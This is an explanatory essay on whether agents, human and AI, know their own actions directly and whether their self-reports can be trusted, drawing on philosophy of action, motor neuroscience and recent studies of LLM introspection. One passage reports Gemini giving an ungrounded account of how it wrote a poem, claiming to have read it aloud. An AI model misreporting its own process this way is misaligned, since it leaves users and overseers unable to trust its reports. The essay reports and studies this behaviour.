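# Do agents have direct access to their own actions, and can their reports of them be trusted?

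## What would it mean to have direct access to one's own actions?

People can usually say what they are doing without checking. A woman at a keyboard can say at once that she is writing to her sister, while a visitor would have to look at the screen. Philosophers call this agential or practical knowledge, and since the 1950s they have argued over how people get it. Some think people know their own actions from the inside. Others think people learn about them through perception and inference, much as they learn about the weather. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the same question in movement and speech, and in recent years researchers have studied a version of it in large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

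The subject borders on self-knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) defines as knowledge of one's own mental states (feelings, thoughts, beliefs, desires). Actions fit that definition badly, because an action starts with an intention, which is mental, and ends with a change in the world that anyone can inspect. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* began the modern debate, held that people know even these worldly actions "without observation", if they do them intentionally. Whether that can be right depends a good deal on which meaning of "direct" is used.

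### From intention to report

Suppose the woman at the keyboard types "their" and then says, "I typed 'their'." Several things happen between her intending to type the word and her saying that she did, and each can go wrong.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She means to write "their" | She has the wrong word in mind for the sentence |
| Motor command | Her brain sends instructions to the muscles of her fingers | Habit supplies "there", which sounds the same |
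| Movement | Her fingers strike the keys | Two fingers fall in the wrong order and produce "thier" |
| Result | Letters appear on the screen | A key sticks, or autocorrect swaps the word |
| Sensory feedback | She feels her fingers move and sees the letters | Her eye slides over "thier" and she reads the word she expected |
| Report | She says "I typed 'their'" | She misremembers, or says what she usually types |

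An error at one step doesn't change the earlier steps. If her fingers fall in the wrong order, she still meant the right word, and her brain may still have sent the right command. So the value of her report depends on which step its information comes from. A report based only on her intention will be wrong whenever a later step fails. If the brain also keeps a copy of the motor command (an efference copy), a report based on that copy could reveal that habit had supplied "there", but not that a key had stuck. The screen shows every wrong letter, but not whether she or the autocorrect put it there, or what she had meant to write.

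Bermúdez (2018), in *First Person Awareness of Agency*, gives a related example. A person tries to set up a meeting by pressing keys to send a group email. If the internet connection is down, he isn't setting up the meeting, so he cannot be aware of setting it up, however convinced he is that he is doing so. He can still be aware of pressing the keys. Whenever someone does one thing by doing another, they can believe they are doing the first when they are not. The typist's slip suggests that this can also happen with the key press itself, when the finger doesn't carry out the command.

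### What was intended, what was done, and why

A typist who says "I typed 'their'" is reporting an action. If she says "I meant to type 'their'", she is reporting an intention, and if she says "I typed 'their' because the keys belong to them", she is reporting a reason. All three are self-reports, which are statements a person or system makes about its own states, actions or reasons. There is no reason to expect her to have the same access to what each one describes.

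If a writer types "thier", she can correctly say that she meant to type "their", but not that she did. She could also mean to type "there", hit the wrong keys and produce "their" by luck. Even when she is right about both her intention and the letters, her explanation may be false. She might say she wrote "their" because she needed the possessive. That is a good reason for writing it, but it played no part if her phone suggested the word and she tapped it without thinking about possession.

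An experiment by Farrer and colleagues, which Bermúdez discusses, separates some of these. Participants lay in a scanner, wearing a glove, and tapped two fingers in steady alternation while they watched a video of the movement delayed by 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. The experimenters told them that the footage would switch at random between their own hand and someone else's, but it only ever showed their own. Over 150 seconds, the participants changed their minds several times about whose hand they were watching. They knew what they were trying to do and could feel themselves doing it, but they misjudged whether the movement on the screen was theirs. Bermúdez suspects that the delay kept them from seeing how their own movements served the goal. The instructions must have contributed too, since people who expect a switch will look for one.

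The evidence on whether people know why they acted is older and better known. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among identical products attributed their preference to quality, when the product's position in the row seemed to have driven the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later narrowed the claim, writing that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when that cause is conscious thinking. So people may have access to why they acted in some cases but not others.

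### Two meanings of "direct"

In one sense, a causal one, an agent has direct access to an action if information about it reaches the agent's report internally from whatever produced the action, without the agent perceiving the result. A typist has direct access if she can say what she typed with the screen off and her fingertips numb, and indirect access if she can say it only after reading the screen.

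The causal sense allows any number of nerve signals between the command and the report. It is therefore much weaker than the direct access some philosophers claim we have to pain. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls acquaintance, no event or process comes between the sensation and the awareness of it. But the causal sense does exclude some knowledge that feels like inside knowledge. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that even proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body, works through the body. When the typist feels her finger go down, she is perceiving an early result of her command, even though nobody else can feel it.

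In the other, epistemic sense, knowledge is direct if the knower does not infer it from anything else. Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it rained in the night knows about the rain indirectly. Many philosophers who say that agents know their actions directly mean that agents do not infer what they are doing, and this stronger sense of direct access excludes inference as well as perception.

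Access can be direct in the causal sense and still rest on inference. The philosopher Sarah Paul thinks that this is how agents ordinarily know what they are doing. *Alienation or Regress* (2020), a paper written against her view, sets it out in two stages. The agent first knows her own intention, to which she has privileged access. She then reasons from it. For the typist the reasoning would run:

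1. I intend to type "their".
2. If I intend to type a short word, at a working keyboard, I type it.
3. So I am typing "their".

She can reach this conclusion without looking at the screen, but it is still an inference, and part of her support for the second premise presumably comes from years of watching her own typing succeed. Paul expects the objection that it does not feel like an inference, and answers that inferences can be quick and unconscious. That seems fair. We would expect the feeling of simply knowing on either account, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

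*Alienation or Regress* asks how the agent knows the second premise. If she treats it as a generalisation about herself, she is predicting her own behaviour as an onlooker might. The paper imagines a woman called Moria who writes each plan in a diary and never departs from an entry. When she reads that she will go to the gym, Moria can reliably conclude that she will go, but she has learned this as a fact about Moria, when it should be something she is deciding. If instead the agent accepts the premise because she already believes she will carry out the intention, she must have inferred that belief too, which requires a further belief of the same kind, and so on. The argument is strongest for plans. The paper extends it to actions in progress, but someone who has already typed half a word has much less left to decide.

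Neither side in this dispute thinks that the typist has to look. They disagree about inference and agree, near enough, about the route.

A plainer difficulty for Paul's schema, and one that matters more for trust, is that the reasoning gives the answer "their" whether or not the fingers produced that word. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, raises a similar objection to any account that rests on ability. Someone painting a wall a perfectly uniform yellow may know that he can do it, and may believe that he is doing it, without knowing that the paint is going on evenly until he looks. For easy acts in good conditions, the inference will nearly always be correct, but it doesn't help when something slips, which is when a report is most useful.

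### Direct, accurate and privileged

Writers often confuse directness with accuracy and privilege. A report is accurate if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains privileged access as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states. To cover actions and machines as well, privileged access can be defined as a way of knowing about oneself that is more reliable than any that an outside observer with similar resources could use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) proposes a similar definition for AI systems, with resources measured by computation. Under this definition, the access need not be perfectly reliable, but it must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

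A report of one's own action can be direct and still be wrong. Suppose a typist's "i" key sticks, so "their" appears on the screen as "ther". She reports that she typed "their", and her report is false even though it comes straight from her motor command, by an entirely internal route. Her colleague has no inside information but gets it right by reading the screen.

A language model can report accurately on itself without privileged access, by inferring the answer from evidence available to others. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. In their example at a low setting, it correctly answered "relatively low", citing the consistency of its recent responses, which anyone can read. (At a high setting it answered incorrectly.) According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which reviews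 follow-up work by Song and colleagues, a different model given the same prompt and text can also infer the temperature, and the original model is no more accurate.

Directness and privilege are harder to separate, because in ordinary life only the person acting has the internal route. The philosopher David Armstrong saw that this depends only on how brains happen to be connected. He thought of introspection as a scanning process in the brain, and allowed that one person's scanner could in principle connect to another person's mind. If a second person had such a link to the typist's motor commands, the typist's access would be just as direct as before but no longer privileged. Privilege without directness is more common. Feeling one's own fingers move is an example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Alex Byrne, who argue that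 self-knowledge can be privileged even if it rests on inference.

An agent can also have privileged access to what it will do without having any to why it will do it. Someone asked how she would spell "accommodate" can find out by spelling it in her head. Her prediction will probably be more accurate than a stranger's, but she learns nothing about how her brain produces spellings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this point about language models that predict their own answers better than other models can predict them. A model may do this by computing the answer in advance, which doesn't require it to represent its own processing.

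### When a report depends on what it describes

A true report can still be worthless as evidence. Suppose the typist says "I typed 'their'" out of habit after every sentence that calls for the word, even when she has typed "thier". She is usually right, but her report tells a listener no more than he could have guessed from her general competence.

Her habit lacks grounding. A report is grounded if it would have been different had the state or action it describes been different. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy and grounding as separate requirements, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes grounding as a causal relation in which changing the property would change the report. An experimenter can therefore test for grounding by altering the state and checking whether the report changes.

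Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They think the most plausible explanation for the whole description is that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work. If so, the description would have been much the same however the model had produced the poem, which suggests it was not grounded in the actual process.

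A report can be grounded without being accurate or direct. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy respond to every change in weight but are never right. A report read off the screen is grounded, because different letters would have led to a different report, but it is not direct. Lindsey's paper therefore also requires that the influence stay internal, which rules out any description the model could have inferred from its own earlier outputs.

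### The two theses

The strong form of the thesis is that an agent knows its own outputs (movements, spoken words, keystrokes or text) only as it knows the outside world, by perceiving results and drawing inferences from them. Gilbert Ryle came close to this view in 1949. He suggested that people's knowledge of their own actions differs from an observer's at most in degree, because they are always present when they act, and he described them as eavesdropping on their own voices and silent monologues.

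In his version of the strong thesis, Ryle granted that nobody can overhear another person's silent monologue. The thesis can therefore allow that people report their own actions better than others do, because they are better placed to observe them, so evidence of this advantage does not refute it. Nor does a confident and correct report with the screen switched off, if the typist could have felt the keys or guessed from habit. A correct report of a slip would count against the thesis if she had no feedback from the movement and nothing else to infer the slip from.

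The opposing thesis is that agents know at least some of their outputs internally, without relying on perception of the result. A stronger, philosophical form adds that this knowledge rests on no inference. The thesis does not require infallibility, which few philosophers now claim even for knowledge of one's own mind in general, or internal access to every output. The strong thesis it opposes contains the word "only", so one secure counterexample would defeat it, though that counterexample might cover few outputs. An agent might know its intentions from within, its movements partly from within, and its reasons hardly better than a stranger could. Paul's typist, for instance, knows from within what she intended but only infers what she did.

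## Can people know what they are doing without observing it?

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is mainly about what makes an action intentional, and part of her answer is that people know their own intentional actions without observation. She proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it.

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) distinguishes several things people can be asking for when they ask "why." If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, a friend who asks why may want evidence ("That's what the sign said"). If all the lights go out, someone who asks why wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, someone who asks why wants his reason, which might be that he needed coffee. Anscombe meant the request for a reason.

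A person can reject Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" by saying "I did not know I was doing that." A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing but not that the plank belongs to his neighbour. He is sawing intentionally, but he isn't intentionally sawing his neighbour's plank. A person can also reject the question by saying that he knew what he was doing only because he noticed it. Schwenkler quotes the example of a pedestrian who notices that he operated the traffic lights by crossing the road. The pedestrian found this out as any bystander might have, so he wasn't operating the lights intentionally. Anscombe concluded that if someone has to observe that he is doing something to know it, he isn't doing it intentionally.

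Anscombe used the position of one's limbs to show that people can know something without observing it. A man who knows that his knee is bent does not rely on a tingle in it. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the example to Anscombe's teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein. When he let his index finger swing gently to and fro, he felt almost nothing, perhaps a slight tension at the tip, yet he could describe the movement exactly. Anscombe called this knowledge because people can be wrong about it. You may think your legs are crossed, and someone can look and tell you that they aren't. She would not say that people "know" where their pain is, because she saw no such room for error there.

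This claim is narrower than it sounds, because on her definition people observe something only if they go by a sensation they could describe separately. Nerves in the knee could supply the information without producing any such sensation, which would make the man's access to his knee indirect in the causal sense. Limbs are also an odd model for actions. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, points out that being aware of a limb's position does nothing to put it there, whereas knowledge of one's own action is supposed to help bring the action about.

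### The shopping list and the wrong button

Anscombe explained that last idea by comparing an agent's knowledge of his own action to a shopping list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list. But if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has picked up the wrong thing and should change what is in the basket.

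She applied the same thought to a man who says to himself "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B. As Teichman explains, she thought his mistake was in what he did, not in what he judged. She called this kind of knowledge practical and borrowed a phrase from Thomas Aquinas to describe it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge comes from the thing known.

David Velleman once complained that Aquinas's formula makes practical knowledge "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious". There are less mysterious readings. Teichman takes the formula fairly literally: my knowing that I am eating beef brings it about that I eat beef. If the meat turns out to be ostrich, the formula doesn't hold. Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, reads it as saying that the knowledge gives the action its structure. His example is a woman who moves her hand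 to crack an egg, to make a soufflé, for her daughter's breakfast. Her grasp of how each step serves the next makes one action out of what would otherwise be a series of movements. He adds that she uses this knowledge to keep the cooking on course.

None of this helps a listener who needs to know which button the man pressed. If he says he pressed A but he pressed B, his report is false, even if the mistake was in his action. Teichman accepts that knowledge of this kind needs no justification and may sometimes be untrue. Most philosophers would not call that knowledge, and anyone relying on the report has reason to agree with them.

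### The yellow wall and the carbon copies

Anscombe herself saw the main difficulty. Even if it is reasonable to say that a man knows without observation how his arm is moving, it is harder to say that he knows in this way that he is painting a wall yellow. As Schwenkler sets out the problem, painting a wall yellow requires changing something beyond one's own body, and the painter can often tell only by perception that this change is happening. So he will often know only by perception what he is intentionally doing.

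A man can be writing a book for years without ever finishing it. Schwenkler argues that he still can't know he is writing it whatever happens in the world, because even the truth of "I am doing" depends on the world. He uses an example from Kevin Falvey. If I put the kettle on and the phone interrupts me, I can still say later that I was making tea. But if I learn that the stove wasn't working, I have to take that back and say I was trying to. In the same way, a painter who has picked up white paint by mistake was never painting the wall yellow, even at the first stroke.

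*Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (2022) states principle (K): necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. Donald Davidson produced the best-known counterexample, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote. A man writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies at once. He doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the copies are coming out, the man is certainly making them intentionally.

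The two cases raise different problems. The painter knows what he is doing but seems to need his eyes to know it. The copier doesn't know what he is doing until he lifts the sheets, and learning it by looking doesn't make his success an accident, as it would for the pedestrian at the traffic lights.

Kieran Setiya responds by weakening the principle so that the copier need only believe he is doing something, such as pressing hard, as a means to making the copies. Speaks thinks the weaker principle is probably true but no longer distinguishes intentional actions from unintentional ones. Someone who alerts a burglar by flipping a light switch also believes that he is flipping the switch, but he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally. Schwenkler suggests instead that the copier acts intentionally because he is ready to correct himself. If he saw that the bottom sheets were blank, he would press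 harder. That seems a better answer, but it no longer requires the copier to know what he is doing, only to be ready to use that knowledge if he gets it.

(K) seems hard to maintain. Schwenkler himself came to accept that people can be mistaken about what they are intentionally doing, can be unaware of it, and can know it through perception. Of the recent writers he surveys, he finds only six who defend the claim of non-observational knowledge without qualification. But the copier case shows only that agents sometimes don't know what they are doing. How they know in the cases where they do know is a separate question, and it has several answers.

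### Knowing only the intention

Perhaps the painter knows without looking only that he intends to paint the wall yellow, or that he is trying to, and learns the rest by looking. Philosophers call this a two-factor view, and Keith Donnellan proposed a version in 1963. The best argument for it comes from mistakes. If the tin holds white paint, the painter is wrong about the wall but right about what he is trying to do, and his experience could have been the same if the paint had been yellow. The copier also fits this view, since he knows what he is trying to do.

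On this view, the agent has no direct knowledge of any action. Anscombe called this "a mad account". Moran reports her saying that the only sense she could give to "willing" was staring at an object and willing it to move. Her criticism is unfair, since a man straining at a stuck jar lid is trying to open it in an ordinary sense of "trying".

Her example of the pump is harder to dismiss. A physiologist asks her to keep a moving object level by working a handle, which requires her to lower her arm at exactly the speed at which it would fall. With practice she learns to do it. She can say that she is keeping the object level, but she pays no attention to her arm and could describe its movement only vaguely. So people don't always know their bodily movement first and work out from it what else they are doing. But Schwenkler adds that if the task is difficult, she will know that the object is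 level only by looking at it.

Moran tries to keep more of the original claim. He argues that observation may tell an agent what is happening, but not under which description he is doing it intentionally. He uses Velleman's example of a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think what he is doing. The man can see the street and which way he is facing, but this doesn't tell him why he is walking there. Schwenkler objects that if the agent relies on sight to know the event and supplies only the description, then he knows only an aspect of the action without observation, which is nearly the two-factor view. This objection seems right. The walker has lost track of his purpose, and the example does little to explain how he knew that his legs were carrying him up the street.

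### Inferring the action

Sarah Paul describes an agent as inferring what she is doing from what she intends and what she knows about her circumstances. A typist may have noticed that the keyboard is plugged in, for example, without observing her own typing. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), Paul thinks that people have grounds even for their beliefs about their own intentions, though normally only the agent has these grounds. She traces these beliefs to the agent's decisions.

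The account is attractive because it needs no special faculty for knowing actions. It also handles the carbon-copy case, because Paul doesn't think intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. The man making the copies intends to make ten, but he lacks evidence that he usually succeeds, so he doesn't know that he is succeeding now.

Other philosophers hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. Grice held that someone who intends to do something wills it and believes that willing it will bring it about. Velleman holds that an intention is a belief that one will act, and that this belief needs no prior evidence because it helps to make itself true. Setiya also counts belief as part of intention, and thinks that knowing how to do the thing justifies that belief. These accounts explain better than Paul's why a decision seems to settle what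 one will do, but they are no better at handling cases where an agent decides to do something, knows how to do it, and still slips.

Schwenkler objects that if I know what I am doing by inferring it from my intention, as Paul holds, then a friend who learns my intention can make the same inference and know what I am doing as well as I do. Only my knowledge of my intention would be privileged. It's not clear that this is a defect, since a driving instructor who knows what her pupil is trying to do may well know as much as he does about whether he is doing it. Schwenkler's second objection is more damaging. A man steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm has good reason to doubt that he will go where he intends. He can know that he is on course only by watching, yet he is steering intentionally. Paul could say that the man combines inference with perception, but then inference is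 not the general explanation of how people know their actions.

### Knowing through perception

Schwenkler accepts that the man in the boat uses his eyes, but denies that this makes the man an observer. He explains why with an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy. A conductor hears the orchestra, as the audience does, but he listens in order to direct it, and he corrects the strings if they go astray. His knowledge is part of a loop in which he perceives what is happening, adjusts it and perceives the result. The pedestrian who sets off the traffic lights adjusts nothing to keep them changing, so his knowledge isn't part of such a loop. On this account, knowledge is practical because of what the agent does with it, and it can come from any source.

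This account handles the wall, the pump and the storm more easily than any other. But "without observation" now doesn't describe how the agent gets the information. The conductor's access to the music is causally indirect, since he learns what the orchestra is playing by hearing it. His role doesn't make him more accurate either. Schwenkler notes that if the conductor mishears the strings, he will feel a need to correct notes that were right. The account explains how doing something differs from watching it, but it gives other people no extra reason to believe what the agent reports.

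Hanna Pickard gives perception a larger role. She thinks people know their basic actions without inference, through proprioception, which she calls body sense. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, objects that such knowledge comes too late. Feedback from the muscles typically takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before the chalk moves. This objection probably doesn't undermine Pickard's view, because the teacher can know her plan in advance without knowing whether the words are going onto the board. Newstead concedes that if the action fails, the teacher was mistaken in claiming to know it.

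### A separate awareness of acting

Christopher Peacocke and Lucy O'Brien think that agents have an awareness of acting that is neither perception of the result nor an inference from the intention. O'Brien thinks people have an inner awareness of their basic actions, the bodily movements by which they do everything else. Peacocke explains why people may trust this awareness by comparing it to sight, a comparison Newstead sets out. Someone who seems to see that she is in a kitchen is entitled to believe it unless she has reason for doubt, because kitchens normally cause experiences like hers. Someone who tries to raise her arm is similarly entitled to believe that it is going up, because trying to raise an arm normally raises it.

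This fits how acting seems from the inside and could explain why people seem aware of acting even when a limb is anaesthetised. It also limits what they know. The woman at the pump handle is hardly aware of her arm movements, so her knowledge that the object is level can't rest on awareness of them, as Schwenkler argues against O'Brien. And Peacocke's entitlement holds only by default. If an injury has cut the nerves to her arm, she can make the same attempt, with the same right to believe that her arm is rising, and be wrong.

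### Is the awareness of acting a sensation?

Tim Bayne thinks this awareness is a kind of perception, and that people sense their own agency much as they sense damage to their limbs or a need for food. Mylopoulos (2014), in *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness*, argues that they don't. She grants that people feel their movements, but argues that no sensation first makes them aware that they are acting rather than being moved. Such a sensation would have to belong to one of the familiar senses or to a new one, and she thinks neither option works.

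Proprioception is the obvious candidate for how people are aware of their actions without observing them. Mylopoulos argues against it by citing the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated the motor cortex of patients during surgery in the 1950s. Their bodies made smooth, coordinated movements that looked voluntary, but the patients said things like "I didn't do that. You did." If these movements felt just like voluntary ones, the feeling can't be what makes people aware of acting. The argument depends on the movements feeling alike, which she infers from observers' judgments that they looked alike.

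Work by Chris Frith and his colleagues suggests that they might not have. The brain seems to use a forward model, which predicts the sensory results of a motor command, to dampen sensations it expects. People rated the touch of a foam-tipped rod on their palm as less tickly and less intense when they applied it themselves than when an experimenter did. Voluntary movements may therefore feel fainter than imposed ones. Mylopoulos replies that the experiment measured the touch on the palm, which is an effect of the movement. She also cites a study by Desantis and colleagues in which participants' key presses always triggered a tone. Participants rated the tone quieter when they believed they had caused it than when they believed something else had. Frith's explanation requires the faintness to produce the belief that one has acted, but the belief may instead produce the faintness.

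Jesse Prinz once proposed that the experience of acting is the prediction, in the form of a sensory image. Mylopoulos objects that people who fumble a movement would then briefly have the impression that they got it right, which she says doesn't happen. Her objection rests only on how errors seem to her, though Prinz later abandoned the view.

Bayne proposes a new sense, located where the brain compares its predictions with the feedback. Mylopoulos objects that eyes and ears take in physical energy, whereas this mechanism takes in the brain's own representations. If that were enough for a sense, she says, people would have a sense of arithmetic. Her better argument concerns a patient known as Mrs GP, whose left hand picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth, to her dismay. The hand moved skilfully, so prediction and feedback presumably matched. On Bayne's account,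 Mrs GP should therefore have felt that she was acting, but she said the hand had a mind of its own.

Mylopoulos makes a good case against these particular theories, but it doesn't follow that access to action is direct. Her conclusion is about conscious experience, and signals from the muscles could inform the judgement "I am typing" without producing any distinctive sensation. The judgement could also be an inference of the kind Paul describes.

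### What the accounts predict about mistakes

Several of these positions lead to predictions about what people will report when an action goes wrong. In the simplest test, an experimenter hides or removes the feedback from a person's slip.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People know only the intention or the trying directly | Without feedback, they report the movement they intended, whatever their body did | Correct reports of slips without feedback |
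| Paul: people infer the action from the intention | Without feedback, they miss slips; a false warning that the keyboard is faulty makes them less sure, even when they type correctly | Correct reports of slips without feedback or other evidence, or confidence that ignores such warnings |
| Pickard: people know basic actions by body sense | They can catch slips with their eyes shut, but not with the limb numb | Knowledge of a numb limb's movements that goes beyond what they could infer |
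| Bayne: people sense agency when prediction and feedback match | Skilful movements feel like one's own | Skilful movements that people disown, such as Mrs GP's |

O'Brien's and Peacocke's accounts yield a prediction only if we specify where the awareness comes from. If it comes from the motor command, people should be able to report a wrong command without any feedback. Schwenkler's account implies that people given false feedback will adjust their movements to suit it. Experiments in which people draw with a hidden hand while watching a distorted line test this, and also whether people know they have adjusted.

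Anscombe's own position is the hardest to test, because whenever report and movement disagree, she can say that the agent's mistake was in the performance. She did hold that in the simplest descriptions of what people do, such mistakes are "necessarily the rare exception", but if that is a necessary truth, no experiment could overturn it. In every row of the table, the experimenter also needs to know what the person intended. Experimenters usually find this out by asking, which assumes that people know their own intentions. Gilbert Ryle and, more recently, Peter Carruthers have argued that this knowledge, too, is largely a matter of interpretation.

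## Do motor commands themselves reach awareness?

If people know what they are doing without feedback from the body, the obvious source of this knowledge is the command that the brain sends to the muscles. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many physiologists and psychologists believed that people can feel this command going out. They called this sensation the feeling of innervation, where innervation means the stimulation of a muscle through its nerves. Its proponents included the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz and Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), argued that the feeling doesn't exist. He thought that people feel only the effects of a command, through the skin, joints, muscles, eyes and ears, and that even the idea of a movement consists of remembered sensations of these effects.

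James asked what goes through a person's mind when he decides to write "Peter" rather than "Paul". He found only the expected feel of the fingers, the sound of the name and its look on paper. He also noted that someone raising an arm can't say which muscles she contracts, in what order or how hard, which would be odd if she felt each command. People's introspective reports differ, so the first argument doesn't settle much. The second is better, but it only rules out a detailed feeling of the command, which Wundt didn't claim. He allowed that the feeling was the same in every muscle and varied only in strength. Ross's *Sensations of Innervation* also quotes a passage in which Wundt treats the sense of movement as a compound, with the outgoing command as one ingredient among several.

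### Heavy limbs and paralysed eyes

Wundt's evidence came partly from patients with a half-paralysed arm or leg. The limb does no more work than before, and perhaps less, yet it feels very heavy. He concluded that the heaviness reflects the stronger command needed to move it. The neurologist David Ferrier replied that these patients are tensing other muscles. When he asked patients to close a paralysed fist, they closed the good one without realising it. He also suggested holding a finger as if to pull a trigger and imagining the pull. This produces a feeling of effort although the finger stays still. The feeling disappears if one keeps breathing normally, so Ferrier thought it came from tension in the chest. James considered this decisive. Ross is less sure, and thinks later work on temporary paralysis shows that commands do contribute to the sense of effort.

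Helmholtz's evidence came from people with paralysed eye muscles. If the muscle that turns the right eye outwards is paralysed and the patient tries to look right, the eye stops partway. The image on the retina then stays still, but objects seem to fly to the right. Helmholtz inferred that people judge where their eyes are pointing by the effort of will they make to turn them. Partial paralysis seemed to show the same thing. If a patient can turn the eye only 20 degrees outwards and quickly reaches for an object in that direction, the hand goes too far out. James mentions a stone-cutter with this kind of paralysis who kept hitting his hand instead of his chisel until he learned to allow for it.

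James replied that everyone had forgotten the other eye. Doctors covered it during these tests to prevent double vision. But the two eyes move together on a shared command, so when the patient tried to look right, the covered eye swung all the way to the right. Sensations from that eye could have made the patient feel that he was looking far to the right, and his finger did point where the covered eye was pointing. This explains the cases at least as well as Helmholtz's account does. A cleaner test is to paralyse both eyes. Ross cites two studies, from 1954 and 1976, in which people completely paralysed by the drug curare knew that they couldn't move their eyes and saw no illusory movement.

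James also drew on a test by two French researchers, Gley and Marillier, of a man who could move his arms but had no feeling in them. They covered his eyes and gave him three bottles to hold, two weighing 250 grams and one, full of mercury, weighing 1,850 grams. In two series of six trials, he judged them all to be the same weight. James reasoned that if the man had felt his motor commands, he would have noticed the extra effort of holding the mercury. This assumes that he sent a stronger command for the mercury, but someone who can't feel a weight may tense his arm equally for all three bottles.

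Some of James's other cases fit his view less well. One patient without feeling in his limbs set out to make a movement with his eyes closed, and the doctor stopped him. The patient didn't notice and supposed that the limb had gone where he intended. James cited such patients to show that people need sensations to guide their movements, but this man had a definite belief about where his limb was without any sensation from it. James could say that the belief came from the image of the movement that the patient had formed beforehand. On James's theory, though, that image triggers the command. If the brain then sent the wrong command, the image would still be of the intended movement, and a person without feedback could never discover the error.

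### Subtracting one's own movements

In 1942 the historian Edwin Boring treated the feeling of innervation as a dead issue. Eight years later, two research groups independently gave the outgoing command a new role, without asking whether anyone feels it. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how one group, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, began with a reflex in flies. When its surroundings drift to the right, a fly turns right to keep its view steady. When the fly turns left on its own, its view also drifts to the right, yet the reflex doesn't turn it back.

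Von Holst and Mittelstaedt found evidence that the reflex stays on while the fly is moving. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal movement its eyes registered. If the reflex were off, this should have made no difference, but once the fly began to turn, it kept circling.

They proposed that the motor centre sends the sensory centre an efference copy of the command, and that the sensory centre subtracts the expected effect of the movement. Let A be the whole incoming signal, R the part that the animal's own movement causes (reafference), E the part that the world causes (exafference), and C the amount that the copy subtracts. Then:

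A = R + E

A − C = E + (R − C)

If the copy (C) equals the reafference (R), the two cancel out and only the exafference (E) goes on to perception (Hoffmann, 2018, *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*). Suppose the fly's left turn shifts its view 10 units to the right. Then R and C are both 10, and nothing remains to trigger the reflex. With the head rotated, the eyes register the shift as −10, but the copy still subtracts 10. The remainder is −20, which would normally mean that the world is moving quickly to the left. The fly turns left to follow it, which produces the same error again.

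Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a fish, covered the other, and saw the same circling. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received input from the rotated eye, but not when he removed other regions. Sperry called the signal a corollary discharge. The term now covers any signal from the motor system that changes how the brain handles sensation, while "efference copy" usually refers only to a signal that is subtracted from sensory input.

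The formula also fits Helmholtz's patient. Turning the eye 10 degrees to the right should shift the image 10 degrees to the left, so C is −10. The eye doesn't move, so R is 0, and the remainder of +10 corresponds to the world appearing to jump to the right. But James's explanation based on the covered eye also accounts for this jump. A simple subtraction also doesn't easily explain why people with both eyes paralysed saw no jump.

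Stronger evidence comes from animals that can't move. In 1974 Murphey and Palka restrained a cricket and recorded from a nerve cell that helps detect the air currents made by predators. Whenever the nerve to a leg fired as if for walking, the cell was inhibited. The leg didn't move, so feedback from movement can't have caused the inhibition.

These experiments establish that nervous systems use copies of motor commands, but not that any animal is aware of the copy. If anything, subtracting the copy makes an animal's own movement less noticeable, because what remains is the part caused by the world. An animal or machine without a copy would have to work out from A alone which part it had caused.

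### Predicting a movement and checking it

A command and a sensation are different kinds of signal. The command tells certain muscles to contract, whereas the sensation may be a shift in the visual image or a pressure on the skin. Before the brain can subtract one from the other, it has to convert the command into the sensations it should produce, and this is the job of a forward model. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe how such a model would work. For someone picking up a cup, the steps are roughly these:

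1. She wants to lift the cup without spilling it, which sets a desired state for her hand.
2. An inverse model works back from the desired state to motor commands that should achieve it, taking into account where the cup is and what shape it has.
3. The commands go to her muscles, and a copy goes to the forward model.
4. The forward model predicts where her hand will go. Her brain compares this with the desired state before the hand has moved, and can adjust the commands.
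5. Her hand moves, and her skin, muscles and eyes send back signals.
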